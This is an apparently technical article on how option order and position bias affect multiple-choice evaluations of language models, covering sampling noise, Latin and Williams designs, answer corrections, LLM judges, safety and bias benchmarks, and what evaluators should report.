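A high score on such a test still doesn't prove that a model memorized the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) asked six leading models to fill in missing parts of MMLU questions and flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, counting partial matches. But a capable model could often infer a missing option from the other three. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows how to check for this with unpublished texts. In a similar quiz about descriptions of places, GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97% of queries. After averaging over positions, it preferred the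 original text on 47.2% of published items and 47.2% of unpublished ones, both far above the 25% expected by chance.

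## Which option orders to use, and how many

A model's score in the published option order is usually close to its average over all orders, but an evaluator who runs only the published order cannot tell whether this holds for a new model. Running every order would show whether it does, but would take many prompts. Four options have 24 orders, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would take 4,752 prompts and MMLU's 14,042 would take about 337,000. A single question with ten options would take about 3.6 million.

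Most evaluators therefore choose one order or a handful for each question. To put every option in every place, they need at least as many orders as there are options. For a question with K options, a Latin square is a set of K orders in which each option appears in each place exactly once. The cyclic orders are the simplest example. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested models that choose from a list without writing any text, and drew a new Latin square at random for each question.

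| Orders for each question | Prompts with four options | Average accuracy | What else an evaluator can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published order | 1 | Biased if the published order is unusually easy or hard | Nothing about order |
| One random order | 1 | Unbiased but noisy | Accuracy by key position, roughly |
| Cyclic orders | 4 | Possibly biased, because options keep their neighbours | Placement range, and a flip rate that is too low |
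| Random Latin square | 4 | Unbiased and less noisy | Placement range, and a flip rate that is too low |
| All orders | 24 | Exact | All of these, exactly |

### The noise in one random order

Suppose an evaluator draws one order at random for each question, and let p again be the share of orders in which the model answers that question correctly. The question scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its score has a variance of p(1 − p). The draws are independent, so the variances add up. Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N²:

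variance of the average = Σ p(1 − p) / N² = (mean of p(1 − p)) / N

standard deviation = √(mean of p(1 − p) / N)

With m independent orders per question, the standard deviation shrinks by a further factor of √m. The table assumes that the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.05.

| Number of questions | One order | Four orders | Ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1.6 points | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
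| 14,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

One random order per question is enough to measure average accuracy on MMLU. On GPQA Diamond, an evaluator would need about ten orders per question to reduce the noise to half a percentage point.

Two runs are enough to estimate the mean of p(1 − p) for a particular model. The probability that a question is right in one random order and wrong in another is 2p(1 − p), so the mean is half the share of questions that switch. If 10% of questions switch, for example, the mean is 0.05. At the switching rates that Ku found on law school questions, the noise from one random order on a test of 198 questions would range from about 0.4 points for the model that switched least to 2.8 points for the model that switched most.

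Extra orders cannot make up for a small number of questions. If a model scores 80% on 198 questions, the usual standard error, which treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, is 2.8 points. This figure already includes the noise from drawing one random order. Using all 24 orders would lower it only to 2.4 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

Option order matters more when two models answer the same questions, because much of the luck in the choice of questions then cancels out. With one order per question, the order noise in the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points, so a two-point lead could easily disappear after another shuffle. Giving both models the same orders reduces this noise if they tend to favour the same positions. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), a study of questions about videos, gives every model the published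 order and the same nine others. These nine are generated from each question's identifier, so anyone can recreate them for a new model.

Some evaluators already ask each question several times because the model samples its answers at random. They can use a different option order each time without asking any more questions, and averaging the results will then reduce the variation from both sampling and option order.

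### Finding unstable answers

A large test doesn't help an evaluator identify which answers depend on option order. If a model misses a question in only one order out of 24, its answer will usually look stable after two or three prompts, however many other questions the test has.

*Maya a1* measured what share of unstable questions could be found by trying only a few option orders. Two random orders found 77% of them with three options, 56% with five and 48% with twelve. Four orders found 92% with five options and 82% with twelve. The figures for five and twelve options are too high, because the study counted a question as unstable only if its answer changed within five and six orders, respectively.

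Ok and colleagues ran some of their models on all 24 orders of four-option questions. The average flip rate was 47.2% over all 24 orders, 37.7% over the four cyclic orders and 35.7% over four random ones. The cyclic orders missed about a fifth of the flips, but the ranking of model and benchmark combinations was almost the same as with all 24 orders (rank correlation 0.997). *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) likewise found that changes over the cyclic orders were the best indicator of changes over all orders.

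Four orders are therefore enough to compare models, if every model gets the same number. A flip rate of 20% over two orders means a model is much less stable than 20% over ten does. The number of options can also distort the comparison. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, 369 questions from one benchmark had only three options. Three options allow only six different orders, so the ten orders used for each of these questions included repeats.

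Liu, Go and colleagues use a measure that depends less on the number of orders. Their pairwise flip rate is the probability that a model gives different answers under two orders. If a model chooses iron in three orders and magma in the fourth, the question counts as a full flip in the ordinary flip rate but as half a flip in the pairwise rate, because the answers differ in three of the six pairs of orders. Adding more random orders makes the pairwise rate more precise but doesn't tend to raise it.

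### Neighbours in rotated lists

Cyclic orders put every option in every position, but they mostly keep the same options next to each other. In the published question about the Earth's core, magma comes directly after iron, as it does in three of the four rotations. Magma comes before iron only in the rotation that starts with magma.

This could bias average accuracy, since people find questions easier when the strongest distractor comes after the key. The bias would cancel out over a whole benchmark if question writers placed distractors at random, but the Chilean exams show that they don't.

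For four-option questions, the bias seems to be small in practice. Ok and colleagues compared the cyclic orders with the eleven other Latin squares that don't contain both an order and its reverse. The cyclic orders gave a flip rate of 37.7% and a placement range of 14.8 points, both similar to the results from the other squares (37.5% to 38.7% and 14.6 to 15.2 points). But about one in ten questions that were stable under the cyclic orders flipped under another of these squares.

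There is more reason to be cautious about rotation when the list of options is longer. Liu, Go and colleagues averaged a small model's probabilities over several orders, then measured the gap between its average accuracy and its worst-case accuracy, which counts a question only if every repetition of the procedure gets it right. On MMLU-Pro, the gap was 8.7 points after averaging over ten rotations and 7.8 points after averaging over only eight random orders. They suggest that rotation preserves some bias because it leaves the relative order of the options largely unchanged.

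An evaluator can balance the neighbours of four options without using more prompts:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | iron | quartz | magma |
| iron | magma | basalt | quartz |
| magma | quartz | iron | basalt |
| quartz | basalt | magma | iron |

Across the four orders, each option takes each place once. It also comes before every other option in two orders and after it in the other two, and directly follows every other option exactly once. The third order is the reverse of the first, and the fourth is the reverse of the second. Statisticians call this a Williams design, and for K options it takes K orders when K is even. Five options need ten orders, because five orders cannot be split equally between "iron before magma" and "magma before iron".

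### Balanced and random answer keys

Showing every option in every position seems to contradict the best-known advice on human exams. Bar-Hillel and Attali argue that examiners should place correct answers at random and never deliberately balance them across positions.

Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation used to balance its answer keys under secret rules. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each position had to hold between four and nine correct answers, and no position could hold more than three in a row. Only about 17% of random sequences would satisfy these and two related rules. The makers of the SAT, an American college admission test, did not disclose their policy, but ten published SATs show signs of a similar one. Random placement would have produced about seven runs of more than three correct answers in the same position, but the tests had none.

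A candidate can exploit this balance. Suppose a test has 20 questions, with exactly five correct answers at each of A, B, C and D. A candidate who knows 16 of the answers counts five at A, five at B, four at C and two at D. Three of the remaining four must be at D, so answering D to all four earns three points, compared with an average of one point for guessing at random.

Bar-Hillel and Attali call this the Underdog strategy. They simulated it on the ten SATs, with 10,000 virtual candidates at each of nine levels of knowledge. Candidates who knew 90% of the answers guessed the rest correctly 33% of the time, and those who knew 10% did so 22% of the time, compared with about 20% for blind guessing. The strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score, on a scale from 200 to 800, which is about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching. No such strategy can beat chance when keys are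 random. The Israeli institute switched to random keys in 1999 because of this work.

The strategy depends on seeing the other questions. An exam candidate can see the whole section and count the answers already given, but a model that gets each question in a fresh prompt can't. The model also can't compare different orders of the same question. Anyone who saw iron at A, B and C in three versions could infer that it must be at D in the fourth, but each prompt contains only one version. Within that prompt, the key is equally likely to be in any position, as it would be on an exam with random keys.

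The advice to randomise also applies when an evaluator puts several questions into one prompt or conversation. Solved examples need care too, since some models in Nowak and colleagues' experiment copied a pattern from them. If the examples have their keys at A, B and C, the key of the test question should not always be at D.

An evaluator who can run only one order per question could still spread the correct answers evenly across the option positions. This removes the noise from a model favouring a position that happens to hold more correct answers, but the gain is small. In Ok and colleagues' data, accuracy varied between positions of the correct answer with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points on average, or a variance of about 0.004. If the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.05, balancing the positions removes only about 8% of the variance.

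### Correcting the answers

An evaluator who uses several orders can also correct a model's answers instead of just averaging its scores. Ok and colleagues compared two main approaches on questions with at least four options. One, PriDe, estimates the model's prior probability for each option letter and divides it out. The other presents each question in one order and in its reverse, multiplies the two probabilities that the model gives each option's text, and picks the option with the largest product.

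In the PriDe example with a doubled prior for A, the model gave magma 46% and iron 38% when the order was magma, quartz, basalt, iron, so it answered magma. In the reverse order, iron moves to A and gets 67%, while magma gets 20%. Multiplying each option's two probabilities gives about 0.26 for iron and 0.09 for magma, so the combined answer is iron.

| Correction | Placement range | Pairs of models that change rank between rotations | Change in accuracy | Change in the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
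|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe reduced the placement range by over 40% but barely changed the flip rate, because 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. Combining each order with its reverse stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and made only 0.9% start. This also left fewer changes in rank, because ranks can change only when answers change.

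The correction mostly makes a model give its most frequent answer in every rotation, whether or not that answer is right. On about two in five of the questions where the answer stopped changing with option order, the model settled on a wrong option, and in nine out of ten of those cases it had already chosen that option most often. The correction did no harm on 38% of these wrongly settled questions, because the model had already answered them wrong in every rotation, switching between distractors.

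Reversing the list removes only some kinds of preference. It swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out. A preference for the two ends over the middle remains in full, because the ends are still ends after the reversal. Human guessers' preference for the middle would also remain. In the models' letter preferences, the part that remains was on average about half as large as the whole.

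PriDe did worse in Liu, Go and colleagues' experiments, where a small model chose from lists of 4 to 151 options. It increased the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 to 12.5 points across seven datasets. The increase came mostly from three datasets with at least 60 options and at most 300 questions, where an estimate from 5% of the questions is very noisy. Averaging over two, four and eight random orders reduced the gap to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points, respectively.

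Tree attention, which isolates the options from one another much like the layout that nearly eliminated flips in *Maya a1*, removed the gap entirely. A model trained with it matched the original's average accuracy of 67.9% and needed only one pass per question. Applying tree attention without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

All these corrections change the system under test. If customers will use a model with a single prompt and ordinary attention, its average accuracy over several orders describes the accuracy they will get. A score from combined answers describes a more expensive system, which runs the model at least twice on every question.

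### Stability without accuracy

A correction can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. Hanna and Feng measured stability and accuracy on their MMLU sample, along with the standard deviation of accuracy across positions of the correct answer.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Flip rate | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points |
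| GPT-4.1 mini, options hidden, matched by a language model | 81.6% | 12.6% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, options hidden, matched by a text-similarity program | 46.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 65.6% | 53.2% | 0.8 |

The text-similarity program gave perfectly stable results because it ignores the order of the options, but it often failed to match a free answer to the right option. With reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose and its preference for certain positions almost vanished, but it still changed its answer on more than half of the questions. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy by key position would have concluded that order no longer mattered.

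Unstable answers still help identify individual questions that a model is more likely to get wrong. In *Maya a1*, the base model was right 41.6% of the time on questions where its answer flipped and 78.6% on the others. Forcing a model to answer such questions consistently doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks.

### What averaging two orders loses

Averaging over orders treats every position equally, but it can also make good and bad answers harder to tell apart. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this for language models used as judges, which compare two written answers to the same prompt. Evaluators often show the judge the pair in both orders and average the results.

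Suppose a judge chooses the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer were better by one logit, a judge with no lean towards the first answer would prefer it 73% of the time. This judge would prefer it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, an average of 60%. Averaging over both orders removes the lean, since two equally good answers would each average 50%, but the better answer is still only 10 points above 50% instead of 23.

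For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's sensitivity to quality falls by a simple factor:

sensitivity after averaging ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

D is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so 36% of the sensitivity remains.

Most real judges lose less sensitivity. Among 15 judges in one dataset, the median judge kept 93% of its sensitivity after averaging, but Llama-4-Scout kept 54% and gemma-3n-E4B kept 71%. An evaluator who ranks judges by sensitivity could therefore discard one that recognises quality well but has a strong lean. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend recording which answer came first and estimating the lean as a separate term in the statistical model.

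The loss comes from averaging percentages. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the better answer are about 3.2 in one order and −1.2 in the other, and their average is exactly 1, which corresponds to the original 73%. The correction that combines an order with its reverse multiplies probabilities, so it works on the log-odds scale. But it requires the model's probabilities, which evaluators often cannot get from closed models.

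The same flattening affects multiple-choice tests. In the extreme case, a model that always answers A averages 25% accuracy on four-option questions, regardless of its knowledge. That score correctly predicts how useful the model will be with lists in random order, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge a better way of asking could bring out.

### Questions that should not be shuffled freely

An option such as "all of the above" can lose its meaning if it is moved. Because such options usually come last, they can also create the appearance of a position effect. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, an option of this kind was the correct answer to 41 questions, and it was option D in 37 of them.

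When GPT-4.1 mini scored each option separately, without seeing any list, its accuracy was 77.4% on questions with the key at D and between 83.5% and 86.6% for the other key positions. Excluding questions with this kind of key raised accuracy at D to 82.6%. Most of the apparent weakness at D therefore came from the kind of question rather than the key's position.

Several other kinds of question also need special treatment:

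| Kind of question | Example | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| An option refers to all the others | "None of the above" | Keep it last, shuffle the others, and leave the question out of the placement range |
| An option refers to certain letters | "Both A and B" | Replace the letters with the texts they stand for |
| The question refers to a place in the list | "Which of the first two materials is denser?" | Rewrite it or keep the published order |
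| A figure or passage uses the same letters | "Which point on the graph shows the peak?" | Label the options with numbers instead |
| The options form a scale | "Strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | Use only the published order and its reverse |

Whether to shuffle options that are numbers or dates is a matter of judgement. Shuffling keeps the question valid but removes an order that may make it easier to read. An evaluator who wants to preserve that order can use only the ascending and descending versions, although a correct answer in the middle of the list will then never appear first or last.

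Worked solutions in the prompt can also contain option letters. If a solved example ends with "so the answer is B", an evaluator who reorders that example's options must update the letter to match.

A new score can be compared with older ones only if it comes from the published option order. Researchers who investigated the 1986 reading anomaly advised against changing a measure used to track change for the same reason. The cyclic orders include the published order, so an evaluator who uses them gets the comparable score without an extra run.

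## Option order in safety evaluations, and what to report

Safety evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, whether it is truthful and fair, and how it chooses when values conflict. Many use multiple-choice questions, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model prefers a certain letter or position, how much this can distort the results depends on whether the questions have correct options and, if so, where the test puts them.

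### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* discusses two multiple-choice tests of this kind. Parts of LAB-Bench cover laboratory skills, such as designing protocols and interpreting figures. Parts of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, cover hazardous biology and chemistry.

Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that scores at least 75% on a test of 200 four-option questions. A model's accuracy depends on the key position, and two versions of the test spread their keys differently:

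| Key position | Model's accuracy | Share of keys, version 1 | Share of keys, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 15% | 35% |
| B | 77% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 74% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 71% | 35% | 15% |
| Score on the whole test | | 74.8% | 77.3% |

The model gets the extra safeguards under version 2 but not under version 1. If the keys were spread evenly across the option positions, it would score 76%. Its placement range of 11 points is below the average of 16.7 that Ok and colleagues measured, so the example isn't extreme. If key position affected the model only as much as it affected candidates in the Iranian entrance test, the two versions would differ by less than half a point.

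With 200 questions, the standard error of the score is about 3 points, so none of these results is clearly above or below the threshold. Adding questions reduces that error but not the error from an uneven answer key, which also recurs with every later model that has the same preference.

Some evaluators give a model several attempts at each question and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure known as pass@k. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), notes that how evaluators combine attempts affects what they measure. Using pass@k across reordered options would be a serious mistake, because a model that always answers A is right in one of the four cyclic orders of every four-option question and would score 100%. With four independent random orders, a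 blind guesser would score 68%.

A few points on one test may not decide how a developer classifies a model's risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, with some uncertainty, after both automated tests and tests run by people. It reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Key position would matter more if a developer used a cheap multiple-choice test to decide whether to run more expensive tests.

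### Tests of honesty and bias

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a misconception. The data file for its original single-answer format lists the correct option first for every question. This order doesn't affect scores in EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used program for testing models, because the harness uses cloze scoring for this test and never shows the model the options as a list.

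If a program turns each stored list in the same file into options A, B, C and so on, the correct answer will always be A. A model that always answers A would then score 100% and appear perfectly truthful, while one that never answers A would score zero. Solved examples from that file would make this worse, because their correct answers would also all be A, and Nowak and colleagues found that some models copy such a pattern. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, can shuffle the options when it loads a dataset, but the evaluator has to switch this on. Counting the correct answers at each position before a run would reveal the problem.

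Option order can also be a problem in bias tests, though a less obvious one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which describes two people from different social groups and asks a question about them. The options are the two people and an answer such as "unknown". In the ambiguous versions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct.

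Option order can distort the results of a bias test in two ways. If "unknown" always came last, a model that favours the last option would look careful, and one that favours the first would look prejudiced. The order of the two people also matters. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and picks the first person listed in the other 100. If the person who fits the stereotype comes first in 60 of those 100, the model will seem to lean towards stereotypes by 60 to 40. Swapping the two people in every question would reverse that split, and averaging the results from both orders would give 50 to 50.

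Rotating the three options puts "unknown" in each position equally often, but it doesn't balance the order of the two people. If the original order is person A, person B, "unknown", then A comes before B in two of the three rotations, so the model in the example would still seem to lean by about 53 to 47. Using all six orders removes both distortions from the average, though many individual answers may still depend on order.

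### Response order in surveys of people

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so survey researchers test whether an answer's place in the list makes people more likely to choose it. In 1987, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin proposed that many respondents settle for the first acceptable answer instead of weighing them all. If so, people who read the options should favour early ones, because they consider those first and may stop there. People who hear the options from an interviewer should favour late ones, which are freshest in their memory when they reply.

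Krosnick and Alwin used the American General Social Survey to test the prediction about reading. Respondents received a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have and chose the three most desirable. Some received the list in reverse order. Respondents chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the card, and the effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

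Mackinnon and Wang, however, argue that the advantage of early options has little practical effect in self-report questionnaires. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites them in its review of the survey literature.

### Models answering questionnaires

Language models receive the options as text, so a model that behaved like a person reading a card would favour early options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, health insurance and employment. They gave the questions to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion weights. They used the probabilities of the letters as if these were shares of a population, then averaged over option orders to measure each model's preference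 for A:

A-bias = average probability of A over the option orders − 1/K

The test puts each answer at A in turn, so a model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero. All 43 models had a substantial preference for A, which was especially strong in those with a few billion weights or fewer. This resembles the human preference for early options, but it persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list. At least part of it was therefore a preference for the letter itself, which Krosnick and Alwin's theory does not predict.

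GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on the order of the options "male" and "female". When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over option orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question. Models trained further to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

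A model that splits its answers evenly between the options can also falsely appear to share a social group's opinions. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10. A model that splits 50 to 50 is 5 points from the first group and 40 from the second, so it seems to agree with the first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explains much of the apparent likeness between models and particular groups in earlier studies. Balancing the order removes the preference for A, but the remaining answers may still not reflect any opinion the model has.

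*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared changing the order of responses with making meaningless changes, such as adding typing errors. For Llama-2-7B, changing the order shifted answers by 24.9 on the study's scale, while the meaningless changes shifted them by between −0.3 and 2.3. For the 13-billion-parameter version, changing the order shifted answers by 45.8, and the meaningless changes shifted them by about 12.

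The shifts also tended to be larger on questions where the model was less uncertain, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.78. This seems to contradict the finding that models change their answers mainly when they are uncertain. One possible explanation is that a strong letter prior makes a model look certain. A model that gives A a probability of 95% in every order appears certain, even though the content of its answer changes whenever a different option is placed at A.

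A similar problem affects questionnaires that ask how far the respondent agrees with a statement. Didenko and colleagues describe work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Some of the statements expressed a trait and others expressed its opposite. People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other, giving correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. If the statements all expressed the trait, or all expressed its opposite, this tendency would look like a coherent personality.

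### Choices that have no correct answer

In tests of values and conduct, a model must often choose between two courses of action. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether an AI system should accept a correction from its operator or carry on with its own plan. "Accept" is option A in 90 of them. The table shows how often three imaginary models choose "accept".

| Model | Published order | Options swapped | Average | Flip rate |
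|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Accepts in 40 questions, refuses in 20, answers A in the other 40 | 76% | 44% | 60% | 40% |
| Accepts in 60 questions, refuses in 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The model that always answers A appears the most willing to accept correction in the published order, although its answers don't depend on what the options say. On a two-option knowledge test with balanced keys, it would score 50%, and an evaluator would recognise blind guessing. Here, its 90% in the published order looks like a firm conviction, and even its 50% average over both orders looks like a moderate view. The average also fails to distinguish the other two models. For tests without a key, reporting three shares is more informative: questions where the model chose one course in both orders, questions where it chose the other in both, and questions where its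 choice depended on the order. For the second model, these are 40%, 20% and 40%.

The GYROval benchmark has this weakness. It contains 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its answers at one end of a scale, such as emancipative rather than obedient. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, always with the options in the same order. They later classified the options by their wording and could tell which one counts towards the score in 141 scenarios. It was the second option in 129 of them.

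A preference for one place could therefore change a score considerably. Suppose place decides a model's answer on a fifth of the items, and the unclassified items follow the same pattern as the others. Always choosing the second option on those items instead of the first would raise the model's score by

0.2 × (0.915 − 0.085) = 0.166

or nearly 17 points. The scores of all 20 models spanned 28.8 points, from 55.1% to 83.9%.

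The benchmark's main evidence of reliability can't rule this out. Didenko and colleagues showed that the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. But a preference for the second option could persist through all these changes and make the ranking look more stable. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that it would add a constant amount to each model's score. A pilot study with both orders found no substantial effect, but its surviving records don't include the models, the number of items or the size of the effect.

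They also asked most models each question 30 times at temperature zero, where the answers hardly varied. Swapping the order in half of those runs would have required no extra runs and would have separated the effect of position from that of wording, since the second option was on average slightly longer and more hedged than the first. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the study in both orders. They suggest checking whether each position receives half of the answers when both orders are combined, and how many answers change after the swap, neither of which requires an answer key.

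### AI judges

An AI judge that compares two replies also makes a forced choice. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, found that eight models chose the second reply about 61% of the time. If a developer always put the new model's reply second, the new model could win about 61% of its comparisons with an equally good older one.

Replacing "Response A" and "Response B" with neutral labels reduced the judge's position bias by 4 to 7 points. With one style of label, telling the judge to avoid position bias increased its preference for the second reply by more than 5 points. Swapping the order of the replies is more dependable, provided that the evaluator records which came first, because a plain average across both orders can hide how well a judge recognises quality.

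Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared swapping with asking the same question more often, at the same cost. Agreement with human judgements was slightly higher with swapping, at 62.5% against 60.9% for GPT-4 and 58.7% against 55.6% for ChatGPT.

Order can still matter when a judge grades one reply at a time instead of comparing two. Padolsey found that clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when clarity was the last criterion listed than when it came earlier.

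### Current guidance

The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, recommends several trials per question, a measure of uncertainty with every result, and full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. These logs preserve the option order, because each prompt contains the list of options. But the guidance doesn't mention option order in its advice on designing and running tests, although multiple choice is one of the two formats it covers. It also excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave, where a position preference is hardest to recognise because there is often no answer key.

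The network based much of its advice on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider pool of questions they represent. It estimates both with generalised linear mixed models, a family that includes versions of the Rasch model, and applies these to 22 AI models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. An evaluator could also estimate the effect of option order in the same analysis by adding a term for the key's position, as Hohensinn and Baghaei did for the Iranian test.

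Gupta and colleagues recommended in 2024 that leaderboards use more random shuffles when they rank models on MMLU. Inspect's shuffle setting accepts a random seed, so anyone with the same data and software can reproduce the orders.

### What to report

A report on a multiple-choice evaluation should include the following:

- The option orders and the random seed. Without them, nobody can repeat the test or give a new model the same orders. A seed may produce different orders in another version of the software, so the version number belongs beside it. Publishing the orders themselves is safer still.
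- The number of keys at each position, in both the test questions and the solved examples. Readers can then work out what a model that always gives the same letter would score, and whether the examples contain a pattern worth copying.
- Average accuracy over the orders, with its standard error and the number of questions. Readers need the error to judge whether a model is clearly above a threshold or ahead of a rival. If the evaluator also reports joint accuracy, it should have its own name, because it falls even when average accuracy doesn't.
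- The flip rate, with the number of orders behind it. It shows how many answers depend on order, which an average conceals. For models that sample their answers, it needs a comparison with an unchanged repeat of the same prompts.
- The placement range. It shows how far an uneven key could move the score, and therefore how cautiously to compare the result with one from another version of the test.
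- The question order, if several questions share a prompt or conversation. Earlier questions can then affect later answers. If each question has a fresh prompt, saying so is enough.

If a test has no answer key, evaluators can report how often the model chose each answer in each option order, instead of accuracy. They can also report how often it chose each position in the list, instead of the placement range.

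An evaluator can report all this in a few lines. For the model in the threshold example, they might write: "Average accuracy was 76.0% (standard error 2.7 points) on 200 questions, each asked in a fresh prompt without solved examples. Each question was asked in four option orders from a random Latin square (seed 17), with the correct answer once in each position. The flip rate was 22% over the four orders, against 5% over four unchanged runs. The placement range was 11 points." A reader could see that the score is too close to the 75% threshold to settle which side the model is on, and that another version of the test might put it below.
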